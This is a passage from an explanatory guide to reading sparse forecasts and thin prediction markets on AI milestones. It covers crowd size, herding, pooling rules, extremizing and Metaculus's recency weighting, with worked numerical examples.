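The score improved by 0.039 between two and eight forecasters and by 0.018 between eight and 32. If ρ is about 0.6, the variance formula gives a similar pattern, with error falling by 19% and then 6%, compared with the observed 17% and 9%. The comparison is rough because Metaculus uses a median and the 0.6 reflects surprises as well as shared mistakes. The table probably also exaggerates the benefit of extra forecasters, since the 32nd arrived later than the second and may have had more news.

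Dillon concluded that he would be about equally confident in a forecast from 10 people and one from 30. Small crowds may do well partly because Metaculus's most active and skilled members are the ones who answer obscure questions.

Readers of the study then resampled the forecasts, drawing random groups of different sizes from the people who answered a question and scoring each group. Accuracy improved up to about 100 forecasters. Forecasts on popular questions also scored better than those on unpopular ones when the groups were the same size, so the popular questions were easier. Removing the questions whose answers were nearly certain eliminated almost all of that difference. Comparing a popular question with a sparse one therefore partly means comparing an easy question with a hard one.

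A later analyst used individual forecasts to draw 5,000 random groups of each size from questions with at least 150 early forecasters. The average score kept improving beyond 100 people, though more slowly. The variation between groups fell sharply up to about 30 people and then changed little, so the main benefit of going from 10 to 30 may be a lower risk of an unusually bad group. This method also overstates the advantage of large groups, because a small random group is more likely to miss the newest forecasts.

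The Good Judgment Project, a forecasting experiment run from 2011 to 2015, had ten teams of highly accurate forecasters, 139 people in all. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the combined forecasts with only two of the teams, or 24 to 28 people, and the error rose by just 6%.

All of this evidence has limits for AI milestones. Dillon left out questions with horizons over a year because he had already found Metaculus poorly calibrated on them, and most milestone questions have longer horizons than that. His most popular questions included many about the 2020 US election and Covid, where information was plentiful. In one tournament on AI progress, crowd size made no difference to accuracy.

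### Whether forecasters copy each other

Herding, or moving one's forecast towards what others have already said, makes a crowd look larger than it is. If ten people think for themselves and 20 more repeat their median, the page shows 30 forecasters but contains only ten independent opinions. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites experiments on social influence in which people's estimates became more alike, but no more accurate, after they saw each other's answers.

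Forecasters on Metaculus have an incentive to herd, because they can earn points with little work by staying near the median. Dillon tested for herding by measuring the width of the middle half of forecasts as each crowd grew. This range should have narrowed if newcomers increasingly copied the median, but it was 19 percentage points with two forecasters, 22 with four and 21 with 32.

The combined forecast also shifted by an average of 12 points as the crowd grew from two to four people, and by 7 points as it grew from 16 to 32. Some of that movement reflects news, but it gives a sense of how much a sparse forecast can change as more people join.

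The test would miss copying that doesn't increase with crowd size. Commenters on the study found signs of this. Forecasters chose the current median more often than expected, even after allowing for their strong preference for multiples of five. Overall, the evidence suggests mild herding on Metaculus. Real-money markets may have more. According to DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied 2,500 markets and suggested that prediction markets encourage herd behaviour.

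On a sparse question, a reader can check for copying by looking at the spread of forecasts and the comments. If nearly everyone is within a point or two of the median and only one person has explained their reasoning, it is safer to count the forecasts as one opinion.

### Thin markets

A market is thin when it has few traders or little money on offer. Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, which list the prices at which people are willing to buy and sell. A buyer takes the cheapest offer first, then the next cheapest. If there are only a few small offers, a modest purchase can use them up and move the price a long way.

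*PSA*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, gives examples from markets that popular bloggers had cited. On Polymarket, moving the chance that Anthropic would reach a $500 billion valuation from 90% to 75% took $59, or about $370 after allowing for other traders' orders on the Yes side. On a Kalshi market about a possible ban on Anthropic's model Claude, the gap between the best buying and selling prices was about 40 cents, so the displayed probability could change by 20 points or more depending on whether the last trade was a purchase or a sale.

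Even when a small bet can move a market's price, other traders may quickly correct it. The blogger Scott Alexander once spent about $2 worth of play money to push a Manifold market from 4% to 95%, and within 40 minutes other traders had pushed it back to 4%. But that market had plenty of attention. The Manifold market on the Anthropic valuation question had almost no activity for six days in March, and there may be nobody watching a market like that closely enough to correct a false price.

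Some markets use an automated market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. A single person can still move the price. In the Good Judgment Project's version, traders started with $10,000 in play money. Buying 100 Yes shares in a new market at 50% cost about $5,500 and raised the price to 60%.

Atanasov and colleagues report that the project also randomly assigned more than 1,300 people to either an order-book market or one with an automated market maker, both covering the same 147 questions. The order-book market was less accurate, with an average Brier score of 0.245 against 0.211 on a scale from 0 to 2. It trailed the other market most on questions with fewer than 100 traders. But the correlation between the number of traders and the gap in accuracy was weak, at 0.17, and traders chose which questions to trade on, so the size of the crowd may not be the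 cause.

Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi provide more recent evidence on volume, but all of it has flaws. According to Manifold's *Calibration*, the site's calibration stops improving somewhere between 10 and 20 traders, and the page quotes a paper that considered 16 enough. This is weaker support for thin markets than it seems, because calibration isn't the same as accuracy. If 36% of markets resolve Yes, a site that priced every market at 36% would be perfectly calibrated, but its prices wouldn't show which markets were more likely to resolve Yes.

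*PSA*'s commenters report that Polymarket's average Brier score falls from 0.09 for markets with up to $10,000 in trading volume to 0.07 at up to $100,000 and 0.02 above $1 million. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* puts the median volume of risk-monitoring markets on Kalshi and Polymarket at $82,000. Some of the apparent benefit of volume may come from differences between questions, as on Metaculus, so the figures don't show that adding money to a thin market would make it as accurate as a busy one. An older study of sports and financial bets by the economist Paul Tetlock found that easier trading did not make prices more accurate and sometimes made them less so.

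*Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a 2026 analysis, compared market prices with the base rate for each market's group. At low volume, prices were only slightly better than the base rate. The first 1,000 units of play money traded brought most of the improvement, and trading beyond 10,000 brought no more. Three days after opening, markets on AI had a skill score of 0.17, where 0 means no better than the base rate and 1 is perfect. Mathematics markets scored 0.05.

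The author had sorted markets by their final volume and number of traders, which nobody could have known when the early prices were set. A commenter pointed this out, and the author agreed and planned to take the post down. The low early scores are still a reason to be cautious about new markets on mathematical milestones, but the exact numbers are not very reliable.

Even very large datasets can leave out the thinnest markets. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket, but excluded markets with fewer than ten trades and had no separate category for AI. The median Kalshi market had 47 trades, and probably fewer traders, since one person can trade many times. Larger trades didn't reliably mean more accurate prices. In Kalshi's political markets, the prices of large trades were biased further towards 50% than those of small trades, though this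 pattern was not robust on Polymarket.

Who trades may matter more than how many people trade. According to the Jerusalem Post, a working paper by Roberto Gómez-Cram and colleagues on 1.72 million Polymarket accounts found that about 3% of traders account for most of the movement of prices towards the right answer. If such traders were spread across markets at random, a market with 23 traders, like Manifold's copy of the Metaculus AGI question, would have about a 50% chance of containing none (0.97²³ ≈ 0.50). In practice, skilled traders choose their markets, and small markets offer them little profit, while long-dated ones tie up their money for years.

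### What to conclude from 3, 10, 30 or 300 forecasters

| Forecasters | Share of the possible gain from averaging | Effective number if ρ = 0.3 | How to treat the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 1.9 | As one or two opinions |
| 10 | 90% | 2.7 | As a real crowd forecast, with a risk of an unusual group |
| 30 | 97% | 3.1 | As slightly more accurate and noticeably steadier |
| 300 | 99.7% | 3.3 | As hardly more accurate than 30 |

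With three forecasters, the reasons matter more than the number, so a reader should look for written explanations and judge them. If the forecasters gave none, the forecast is weak evidence.

Ten forecasters is a reasonable minimum for treating the result as a crowd forecast, provided they have updated recently and don't all appear to be repeating one argument. Going from three forecasters to ten matters more than going from 30 to 300. Above 30, a reader learns more by checking whether a group with different knowledge agrees than by waiting for more similar forecasters.

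In a crowd of 300, someone has probably noticed any obvious problem with the question or important news, an advantage the formula omits. But 300 people can still share a mistake about how quickly AI will advance, so their forecast deserves only slightly more weight than the same forecast from 30.

For markets, the cost of moving the price is a better guide than the number of traders. If a few hundred dollars would shift the price by 15 points, or the best buying and selling prices are 40 points apart, the displayed probability is better read as a wide range than as a single number. The midpoint between the two prices can serve as the estimate, but it should get about as much weight as a forecast from three people unless recent trades or comments show that informed traders have looked at the market.

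## Combine a few forecasts and decide whether to extremize

Suppose a reader finds different forecasts of the same event from three panelists, a blog post and a small market. The reader needs to combine them into one number before deciding how much to trust it. This requires choosing a pooling rule and deciding whether to extremize, which means pushing the pooled forecast further from some reference point to make it more confident. When all the forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the usual pooling rules tend to agree to within about three percentage points. Forecasts of rare events are often well below 10%, where either choice can change the result by a factor of two or more.

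### Three ways to pool

The mean is the sum of the forecasts divided by their number. The median is the middle forecast, or the point halfway between the middle two if there is an even number. To get the geometric mean of odds, you convert each probability p into odds, p/(1−p), multiply the n odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result back into a probability by dividing it by one plus itself. Averaging the log-odds and converting back gives the same answer and is easier by hand.

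Suppose five people give a milestone chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 40%. Their log-odds are −4.60, −3.89, −2.94, −2.20 and −0.41, which average −2.81. That corresponds to odds of 0.060, or a probability of 5.7%. The table shows how each rule's result changes when one person's forecast changes.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 11.6% | 5% | 5.7% |
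| 0.1% instead of 1% | 11.4% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 0.01% instead of 1% | 11.4% | 5% | 2.3% |
| 80% instead of 40% | 19.6% | 5% | 8.0% |

The 40% forecast contributes eight of the mean's 11.6 percentage points, and the mean barely changes when the lowest forecast falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The geometric mean of odds responds to proportional changes, so if one of five people cuts their odds tenfold, the pooled odds fall by 37%, whatever odds that person started with.

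### Which rule suits which forecasts

The mean is right when the forecasts describe different cases and only one case is real. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, use the example of a question about "Cambridge", which could mean the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one city and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, its chance of being true is the mean, 55%.

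The same applies to models of AI progress that exclude one another. A reader might put 60% on the view that current training methods are enough to reach a milestone and 40% on the view that it takes a breakthrough. If the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 on the first view and 2% on the second, the overall chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 2% = 30.8%. A geometric mean of odds with the same weights would give 17%, which is too low, because the 2% chance under one view doesn't reduce the 50% chance under the other.

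The geometric mean of odds is a better default for forecasts from people, because each person has usually already averaged over the possibilities they can think of. One argument for it is that if everyone agrees a piece of news triples the odds, the result is the same whether the odds are tripled before or after pooling. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives different results. Pooling 1% and 50% gives 25.5%, and tripling the odds of that gives 51%. Tripling the odds first gives 2.9% and 75%, whose mean is 39%.

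Defenders of the mean can reasonably reply that news favouring the event is also evidence about who is the better forecaster, since the person who said 50% had more reason to expect it. A reader who averages because one of the two is right, but doesn't know which, should give the person who said 50% more weight after the news. With the updated weights, the answer is 51% in either order. Consistency therefore doesn't settle the matter, and the stronger argument for the geometric mean of odds is its track record.

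That record is good, though the margins are small. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2015), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, scored the forecasts of 44 superforecasters on 123 international events. Each event had 17 to 34 forecasts, so most of these crowds were sparse. The mean had a Brier score of 0.132, and the average of the log-odds had a score of 0.128 (lower is better). A larger test on Metaculus, described below, points the same way.

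The median protects against mistakes. If four people say 0.5% and a fifth misreads the question and says 50%, the median is still 0.5%, while the geometric mean of odds is 1.4% and the mean is 10.4%. But the median ignores how far away the other forecasts are. One of the four who said 0.5% could instead say anything from 0.01% to 4.9% without changing the median, even if that person knew something the others didn't. Removing an obvious mistake and taking the geometric mean of odds of the rest is better, but a reader who can see only a platform's median can't do that.

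### Pooling forecasts of dates

To combine forecasts of when a milestone will happen, a reader can average the forecasters' probabilities that it will have happened by each date. Another option is the geometric mean, which multiplies the n forecasters' probability densities at each date, takes the nth root, and rescales the result so that it adds up to 100%.

These methods can give very different answers. Suppose two forecasters' distributions are bell curves with standard deviations of two years, one centred on the start of 2030 and the other on the start of 2040. Averaging them gives two peaks and a 7% chance that the milestone arrives between the start of 2033 and the start of 2037. The geometric mean gives a single peak at the start of 2035 and a 68% chance of arrival in those four years, although each forecaster gives that period only a 7% chance.

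The geometric mean is right when forecasters have seen different samples of the same kind of evidence. In an example from Tammet and colleagues, a model fails 12 of 20 tasks in one test and 18 of 20 in another, and each tester has a distribution for its true failure rate. The geometric mean of the two distributions is exactly what someone would conclude from 15 failures in 20. Disagreements about AI dates seldom arise this way. People who expect AGI in 2030 mostly differ from those who expect it in 2040 about how AI development works, so the arithmetic mean is the safer default, and the wide range it produces reflects their disagreement.

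A reader who needs only the chance by one particular date can pool the forecasters' chances for that date as yes/no forecasts. Yearly rates are riskier to pool. If one person gives a milestone a 1% chance each year and another gives it 20%, the geometric mean of odds is 4.8% a year, or 39% over ten years. Converting each forecast to ten years first gives 10% and 89%, which pool to 48%. With the mean, pooling the yearly rates first gives 67% over ten years, and converting first gives 49%. None of the three rules always gives the same answer both ways, so it is best to convert every forecast to the period that matters before pooling.

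### What distorts small probabilities

Rounding a probability loses little accuracy near 50% but can lose a lot near 0% or 100%. Someone who says 1% may mean anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a threefold range in the odds. The political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and his co-authors rounded hundreds of thousands of geopolitical forecasts to coarser scales to measure the loss in accuracy. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, which is interested in forecasting mass atrocities, that precision helped most at very small probabilities.

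Platforms also set a floor on how low a forecast can go. The Metaculus data that analysts used in 2021 covered only whole percentages from 1% to 99%, so a person who believed 0.1% appeared in it as 1%. In the five-person example, that alone would raise the geometric mean of odds from 3.7% to 5.7%. When several forecasts are at the lowest value a site allows, the true opinions may be lower. Real-money markets have a softer floor, because a trader who buys No at 98 cents can gain at most two cents a share and so has little reason to correct a 2% price that should be 0.2%.

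Small probabilities are also hard to elicit. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a long-known instability in how people judge them. People mostly treat very unlikely events as if they had no chance at all, but tend to overrate them when asked to think about them. Merely asking about an obscure catastrophe may therefore raise the forecasts for it. The institute listed better ways of eliciting low probabilities among its research priorities, and no method has become standard. Readers who collect forecasts themselves can at least ask for odds such as "1 in 400", so that people are less inclined to round to the nearest percent.

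A single forecast of exactly 0% makes the geometric mean of odds zero regardless of the other forecasts, because its log-odds are minus infinity. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar sensibly replaced forecasts of 0 and 1 with 0.001 and 0.999, but the replacement value matters in a small group. If the lowest of the five forecasters had said 0%, the pooled forecast would be 3.7% with a replacement of 0.1% and 2.3% with a replacement of 0.01%.

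### Why a pooled forecast may be too cautious

The argument for extremizing is that forecasters know different things. Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, quote Jonathan Baron and colleagues' 2014 observation that if everyone says 60% for different reasons, a person who knew all the reasons could be much more confident than 60%. If the starting point is even odds and five people each have independent evidence that justifies 60%, or odds of 1.5 to 1, their combined evidence justifies odds of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1. That is a probability of 88%, whereas the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds would all give 60%.

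An example from Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, shows why an average of forecasts can be underconfident. A coin has an unknown chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Two experts each see a different flip, and both flips are heads. Each expert gives the next flip a two-thirds chance of heads, so their average is also two-thirds, but someone who had seen both flips would say three-quarters. Each expert's forecast combines one flip with the same starting assumption about the coin. Averaging the forecasts counts that assumption twice, which pulls the result towards 50%.

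Satopää and Ungar (2015) prove a general version of this in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*. When forecasts differ, a weighted average of them is never the best possible forecast, because no set of information about the outcome would lead to it.

None of this shows how far to extremize, because you can't tell from the forecasts how much evidence the forecasters share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar describe a basket holding a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws one coin, and two forecasters each see it land heads and conclude that there is a two-thirds chance it is the two-headed one. Two-thirds is still the right answer if they watched the same flip, but if they watched separate flips, the right answer is four-fifths.

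Good calibration doesn't remove the difficulty. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows that the same pattern of calibrated forecasts can fit many different true probabilities. The paper also describes a case in which the pattern determines the true probabilities. One expert says 1/3 each day for the first two-thirds of a period and 2/3 for the rest. Another says 2/3 for the first third and 1/3 afterwards. If both are calibrated, the event must happen on two-thirds of days in the first third of the period and two-thirds in the last. For the first expert's 1/3 to be right on average, the event must then never happen in the middle third, when both experts say 1/3. Any of the three rules would pool their forecasts to 1/3, but the true probability is zero. Forecasters would need a long series of outcomes to discover something like this, and a first-of-its-kind milestone has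 no past outcomes to check.

### How much to extremize

The simplest method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d. With d = 1, the result is the geometric mean of odds, and a larger d pushes it away from 50%.

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derive a formula of this kind with a single parameter, reasoning that forecasters report probabilities too close to 50%. *Extremizing with the logistic model* gives a short derivation. If everyone reports log-odds that are a fraction s of what they should be, plus a random error, averaging cancels the errors and dividing by s corrects the bias toward 50%. The factor d is therefore 1/s.

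Satopää, Baron and colleagues tested their formula on more than 1,300 people's forecasts of 69 geopolitical events, and it beat several widely used alternatives. The best factor remained uncertain, though, with a range of 1.16 to 3.92 according to Jaime Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021). In the five-person example, the lowest factor turns 5.7% into 3.7%, and the highest turns it into about 1 in 60,000. A factor estimated after the outcomes are known may also fit the quirks of those 69 events.

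The model of Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar explains why the best factor varies. They treat everything that determines an event as a pool of small pieces of information, some pointing to Yes and some to No. Each of n forecasters sees a share δ of the pool, and any two of them have a fraction λ of their information in common. The right factor is then:

factor = γ√(1−δ) / √(1−δγ), where γ = n / (1 + (n−1)λ)

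This γ has the same form as the effective number of forecasters, with shared information in place of correlated errors. The factor applies to a scale called probit, which resembles log-odds in stretching out the differences near 0% and 100%. If five forecasters each see a tenth of the relevant information, the factors are:

| Information that any two forecasters share | Factor |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7 |
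| 30% | 2.5 |
| 60% | 1.5 |
| 80% | 1.2 |
| All | 1.0 |

Results from the Good Judgment Project fit this. Extremizing generally improved the project's averages, but the average of a team of superforecasters, who had worked together and read the same material, often needed little or none. Averages of forecasters who rated their own expertise highly also needed less. Forecasters of AI milestones share much of their information, and on Metaculus they can see the crowd's number before entering their own. Nobody has measured their overlap, but 80% or more, and so a factor of 1.2 or less, seems more plausible than 30%.

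Neyman and Roughgarden take a different approach and ask for one factor that works tolerably well when nobody knows the overlap. For n forecasters, their factor is:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The extremizing factor is 1 for one forecaster, 1.29 for two, 1.53 for five, 1.62 for ten and 1.69 for 30. It approaches √3 (about 1.73) as the group grows.

Neyman has called this factor optimal for the worst case. In that case, an opponent who knows the reader's pooling method chooses what each forecaster knows so as to make the method do as badly as possible. The opponent's only restriction is, roughly, that each additional forecaster's information must add less than the one before. Neyman and Roughgarden measure how much a method reduces squared error compared with knowing only the base rate, as a share of the reduction that someone with all the forecasters' information would achieve.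 With five forecasters, trusting one at random guarantees at least 20% of that reduction, averaging guarantees 34%, and extremizing the average by 1.53 guarantees 41%.

The factor is a compromise between two situations. Extremizing only does harm if all five forecasters have the same information, but if their information is entirely separate, the best factor in Neyman and Roughgarden's example is 5. They prove that no single factor for five forecasters can guarantee more than 56% in both situations. They also prove that no method has a better guarantee than theirs for two forecasters, but there may be better methods for larger groups. A method that is best in the worst case also need not be the best on ordinary questions.

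They designed the method for estimates of quantities, such as next year's economic growth, and Sevilla applied it to log-odds. Neyman commented on a draft of Sevilla's post that it isn't clear what the prior means for log-odds, and that the extremizing factor should ultimately come from data. He also suspected that a reader should extremize less when the forecasts are close together, since this suggests that the forecasters have similar information.

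### Choose the reference point first

Neyman and Roughgarden don't push the average away from 50%. They push it away from the prior, the estimate that everyone would have given before seeing any particular evidence. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis, stresses that knowing the prior is what makes the better guarantee possible. On the log-odds scale, the formula becomes:

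new log-odds = reference + d × (pooled log-odds − reference)

Lichtendahl and colleagues define extremizing in the same way, and illustrate it with Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days. A 40% forecast of rain there is bolder than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. Extremizing both forecasts away from 50% would lower them, treating strong evidence of rain as evidence against it.

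It is easy to make the same mistake with forecasts of rare milestones. The pooled forecast in the example is 5.7%, and with five forecasters the extremizing factor d is 1.53. How far extremizing moves the forecast, and in which direction, then depends on the reference point.

| Reference point | Forecast after extremizing |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1.35% |
| 10% | 4.2% |
| 5% | 6.1% |
| 2% | 9.7% |
| 1% | 13.5% |

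Measured from 50%, the five forecasters seem to have good reasons to think the milestone won't happen, and extremizing lowers the forecast to 1.35%. But if similar milestones happen 2% of the time, the forecasters have collectively found reasons to think this one is nearly three times as likely as usual. Accounting for their different evidence should then raise the forecast. Extremizing from 2% gives 9.7%, about seven times the first result, with the same forecasts and the same d.

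The gap is much wider if the forecasters' evidence is fully independent. Tammet and colleagues show that the right method is then to multiply the forecasters' odds and divide out the extra copies of the prior odds. The five forecasts would justify a probability of 82% with a 2% prior, but only about one in 1.2 million with a 50% prior. Neither number is credible for an AI milestone, since the forecasters' evidence is far from independent, but the difference shows how strongly the result depends on the prior.

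For most AI milestones, the prior is hard to establish because it depends on which wider class of events a reader picks. A commenter on Sevilla's post suggested two substitutes. One is an earlier combined forecast on the same question, which means extremizing in the direction the crowd has moved since. The other is the forecast of a well-calibrated group that has done little research on the topic, as a reference point for the experts' forecasts. Neither has been properly tested, and questions with few forecasts rarely have the data needed for either.

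### Sevilla's test on 899 Metaculus questions

Sevilla applied Neyman and Roughgarden's factor to 899 resolved yes/no questions on Metaculus and compared it with simpler rules. Every method in the table except the last, which uses no forecasts, gives recent forecasts more weight. Log loss is the log score with the minus sign removed, so lower is better in both columns.

| Method | Brier score | Log loss |
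|---|---|---|
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |
| Best fixed factor (1.55), away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.350 |
| Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Metaculus's own weighted prediction (774 questions) | 0.111 | 0.361 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Median | 0.121 | 0.381 |
| Mean | 0.122 | 0.392 |
| Always saying 36% | 0.230 | 0.652 |

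The 36% is the share of these questions that resolved Yes. Sevilla knew it only because the questions had already resolved, and he acknowledged that using it was in a sense cheating. To check whether a forecaster could have known it in time, he recalculated the share after each question resolved, and it mostly stayed between 28% and 37%. That supports his use of a base rate on Metaculus as a whole, but 36% may not be the right base rate for any one question about a rare event.

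Extremizing away from 50% improved the Brier score by 0.005, and using the actual base rate improved it by another 0.005. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more, improving the score of the geometric mean of odds from 0.130 to 0.116.

The test has two limits for sparse forecasts. In a nearly identical set of about 850 questions, half had 78 or more forecasters and only about one in ten had fewer than 34, so Sevilla's results are weak evidence about groups of five or ten. Also, 36% is close enough to 50% that choosing between them moves a large group's forecast by only about 0.4 in log-odds, while choosing between 50% and 2% moves a five-person forecast by about 2.1.

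### The case against extremizing

Simon M, a pseudonymous forecaster whose code Sevilla had adapted for the test, argued that the gains from extremizing came from underconfidence that the Metaculus crowd had already corrected. By the site's own measure, its forecasts were 22% underconfident before 2020 and 4% underconfident from then until Simon M's analysis in 2021. Extremizing helps an underconfident crowd by definition, but if the crowd has become well calibrated, extremizing makes it overconfident.

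Simon M also pointed out that, in hindsight, some factor will improve any set of forecasts that wasn't perfectly calibrated. A factor of 2.5 gave a worse log loss (0.386) than the plain geometric mean of odds (0.370). Sevilla then tried a factor of 1.5, which did better than both. On a public platform, forecasters have already seen each other's numbers and moved towards them, so they have absorbed some of the information that extremizing is supposed to add. Simon M thought this applied even more strongly to betting markets.

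Sevilla replied that a crowd's confidence should change gradually, so a factor that worked on the last 100 questions should work on the next 100, and gave that about a 70% chance. Simon M then tested this procedure on the site's past questions. Over the most recent 200 or so, the tuned method was marginally ahead of the plain geometric mean of odds and the median, but the three were practically indistinguishable. The choice of pooling rule also mattered less by then. On the 330 most recent questions, the Brier scores were 0.090 for the geometric mean of odds, 0.091 for the median and 0.094 for the mean.

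This side of the argument is stronger for public platforms. Extremizing makes more sense for a recruited panel, but only if its members answer separately and have different evidence.

Other researchers have fitted the combination to data instead of looking for one universal factor. Lichtendahl and colleagues fitted their formulas to past loan defaults and used-car defects and found that the best combination is sometimes less extreme than the average forecast, particularly when forecasters share information. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* pools language models' forecasts with coefficients learned from earlier questions. On the log-odds scale, the pool extremizes if those coefficients add up to more than 1 and makes the forecast less extreme if they add up to less than 1.

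Tammet and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about extremizing, whether the forecasters are enthusiasts or sceptics. If two forecasters have independent evidence but each states log-odds twice as large as the evidence justifies, the exaggeration cancels the need to extremize, and the plain geometric mean of odds is exactly right. They also prove that, for any two forecasts, taking the mean, taking the geometric mean of odds and multiplying the odds all give results on the same side of 50%. So counting how often each rule predicts the right outcome can't show which is better for events whose chances are all below 10%.

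All the methods that learn an extremizing factor need many resolved questions from the same crowd. A dozen forecasters on a first-of-its-kind AI milestone don't have such a record, so a reader has to decide without one whether to extremize.

### A rule for a sparse question on a rare event

For most such questions, it is best to pool the forecasts with the geometric mean of odds and not extremize, for two reasons besides the doubts about the extremizing factor.

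The first is that errors in the two directions are not penalized equally. If the true chance is the pooled 5.7%, pushing the forecast down to 1.35% worsens the expected log loss by about 0.040, while pushing it up to 9.7% worsens it by about 0.011. Extremizing away from 50% always lowers the forecast for a rare event, which is the direction with the larger penalty.

The other reason is that most readers will combine the forecast with their own estimate. If a reader uses their own prior as the reference point, extremizing by d and then giving the result a weight of w has the same effect as giving the original forecast a weight of w × d. For example, a weight of 0.3 with a factor of 1.53 is equivalent to a weight of about 0.46. It is clearer to make the whole adjustment when choosing the weight.

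Readers who want a single crowd number, for example to publish, can follow these steps:

1. Convert every forecast to the same event and the same date. Remove a forecast only if it rests on a clear mistake, such as misreading the question.
2. Pool the forecasts with the geometric mean of odds. Use the mean for models that exclude one another, and the platform's median if nothing else is available.
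3. Replace any 0% with 0.1%, then try 0.01%. If the result falls by more than a third, publish a range.
4. Write down a plausible range of base rates, ideally before looking at the forecasts. If the pooled forecast falls inside that range, stop, because it isn't clear in which direction to extremize.
5. If it falls outside, extremize only if the forecasters answered separately, gave different reasons and have no record of overconfidence. Push away from the nearest end of the range, with a factor of about 1.2 if they follow the same news, and never more than Neyman and Roughgarden's factor for a group of that size.

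The five-person forecast of 5.7% is above the base rates of 1% to 3%. If the forecasters passed the test in step 5, extremizing by a factor of 1.2 away from 3% would raise the forecast to 6.5%. Leaving out the person who said 40% would change it more, from 5.7% to 3.2%, so it is more useful to check whether that person's forecast should be included.

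## Decide whose forecasts count more

So far, every forecaster in a pool has counted equally, but readers often know when each person last forecast and sometimes how accurate they have been. On a sparse question the dates usually matter more, because a couple of forecasts made before recent advances in AI can distort the result more than any plausible difference in skill.

### How Metaculus favours recent forecasts

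Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, numbers these from oldest to newest, and weights them by position:

weight of the nth oldest forecast ∝ e^√n

On a yes/no question, the Community Prediction is the weighted median, which has half of the total weight on either side. With 20 forecasters, the newest forecast has a weight of e^4.47 = 87.5, about 32 times the oldest forecast's weight of e¹ = 2.7.

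| Position among 20 forecasts | Share of the total weight |
|---|---|
| The oldest | 0.4% |
| The oldest ten together | 17.7% |
| The next five together | 28.5% |
| The newest five together | 53.8% |
| The newest | 13.4% |

The newest five of 20 forecasts can therefore outweigh the other 15. If 15 people said 10% in 2024 and five others said 40% last month, the Community Prediction is 40%. If only four of the 20 had said 40%, they would have 45.4% of the weight and the Community Prediction would still be 10%. So when a question has few forecasters, one person's update can move the published number by 30 points. Metaculus's rule of thumb is that about √N of N forecasters have to update to change the result substantially, which is four or five people out of 20 and about 44 out of 1,900.

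Uneven weights lose some of the benefit of averaging. With these weights, a mean of 20 forecasts cancels individual errors about as well as an equally weighted mean of 12. That small loss is worth accepting if the newer forecasts are better informed, and in Sevilla's test on Metaculus questions, recency weighting improved accuracy more than extremizing did.

The formula weights forecasts by their order and ignores their dates. If the newest of 20 forecasts is two years old, it still gets 13.4% of the weight, and the page shows a Community Prediction that looks current.

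Old forecasts have more influence on questions about quantities than on yes/no questions. For quantities, according to Metaculus, the Community Prediction averages the forecasters' distributions. If it treats dates the same way, the 15 older forecasters in the example would supply 46% of the probability on a "when" question, even though the newer five would outvote them on a yes/no question.

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024) applies Metaculus's e^√n weights to each person's successive forecasts, so someone's tenth forecast would count almost nine times as much as a newcomer's first. Metaculus's own description differs and is the safer guide to its site. The paper also reports how two other forecasting sites combine forecasts. Good Judgment Open averages the most recent 40% of each forecaster's forecasts, while INFER starts with the mean of all forecasts and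 later gives more weight to people with the best records.

### How to spot a stale aggregate

An aggregate is stale if it would be different had its forecasters looked at the question again today. Metaculus limits staleness by withdrawing a forecast after 10% of the question's lifetime, unless the forecaster updates it, reaffirms it or has chosen a different percentage. That is three days on a one-month question. The infectious-disease question from the "Five Years After AGI" series is open for about eleven and a half years, so a forecast there can count for about 14 months without being updated or reaffirmed.

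Copying the community forecast makes it harder to see when opinions are out of date. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) argues that people who enter the community's number to collect points seldom come back to update, which makes the aggregate "sticky". Someone who copies a two-year-old median today also becomes the newest forecaster, which on a 20-person question gives that old opinion another 13.4% of the weight.

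A reader can run four checks:

- **Count the updates.** Metaculus's data feed lists the number of forecasters and the number of forecasts separately. If 20 people have made 23 forecasts, almost nobody has returned. If neither count has changed for six months, nobody has even reaffirmed.
- **Look for a response to news.** The graph should move at least a little after an event that bears directly on the question, such as the release of a much stronger model.
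- **Allow for time passing.** Suppose a question about an event by the end of 2030 stood at 40% at the end of 2026. If the chance is the same each year, a year without the event should bring the forecast down to about 32%. A forecast that stays at 40% needs good news to justify it.
- **Compare it with a busier question.** The median date for the first general AI system became more than two years earlier between June and July 2026. If a thin question about a similar capability didn't move at all that summer, its forecasters probably weren't looking.

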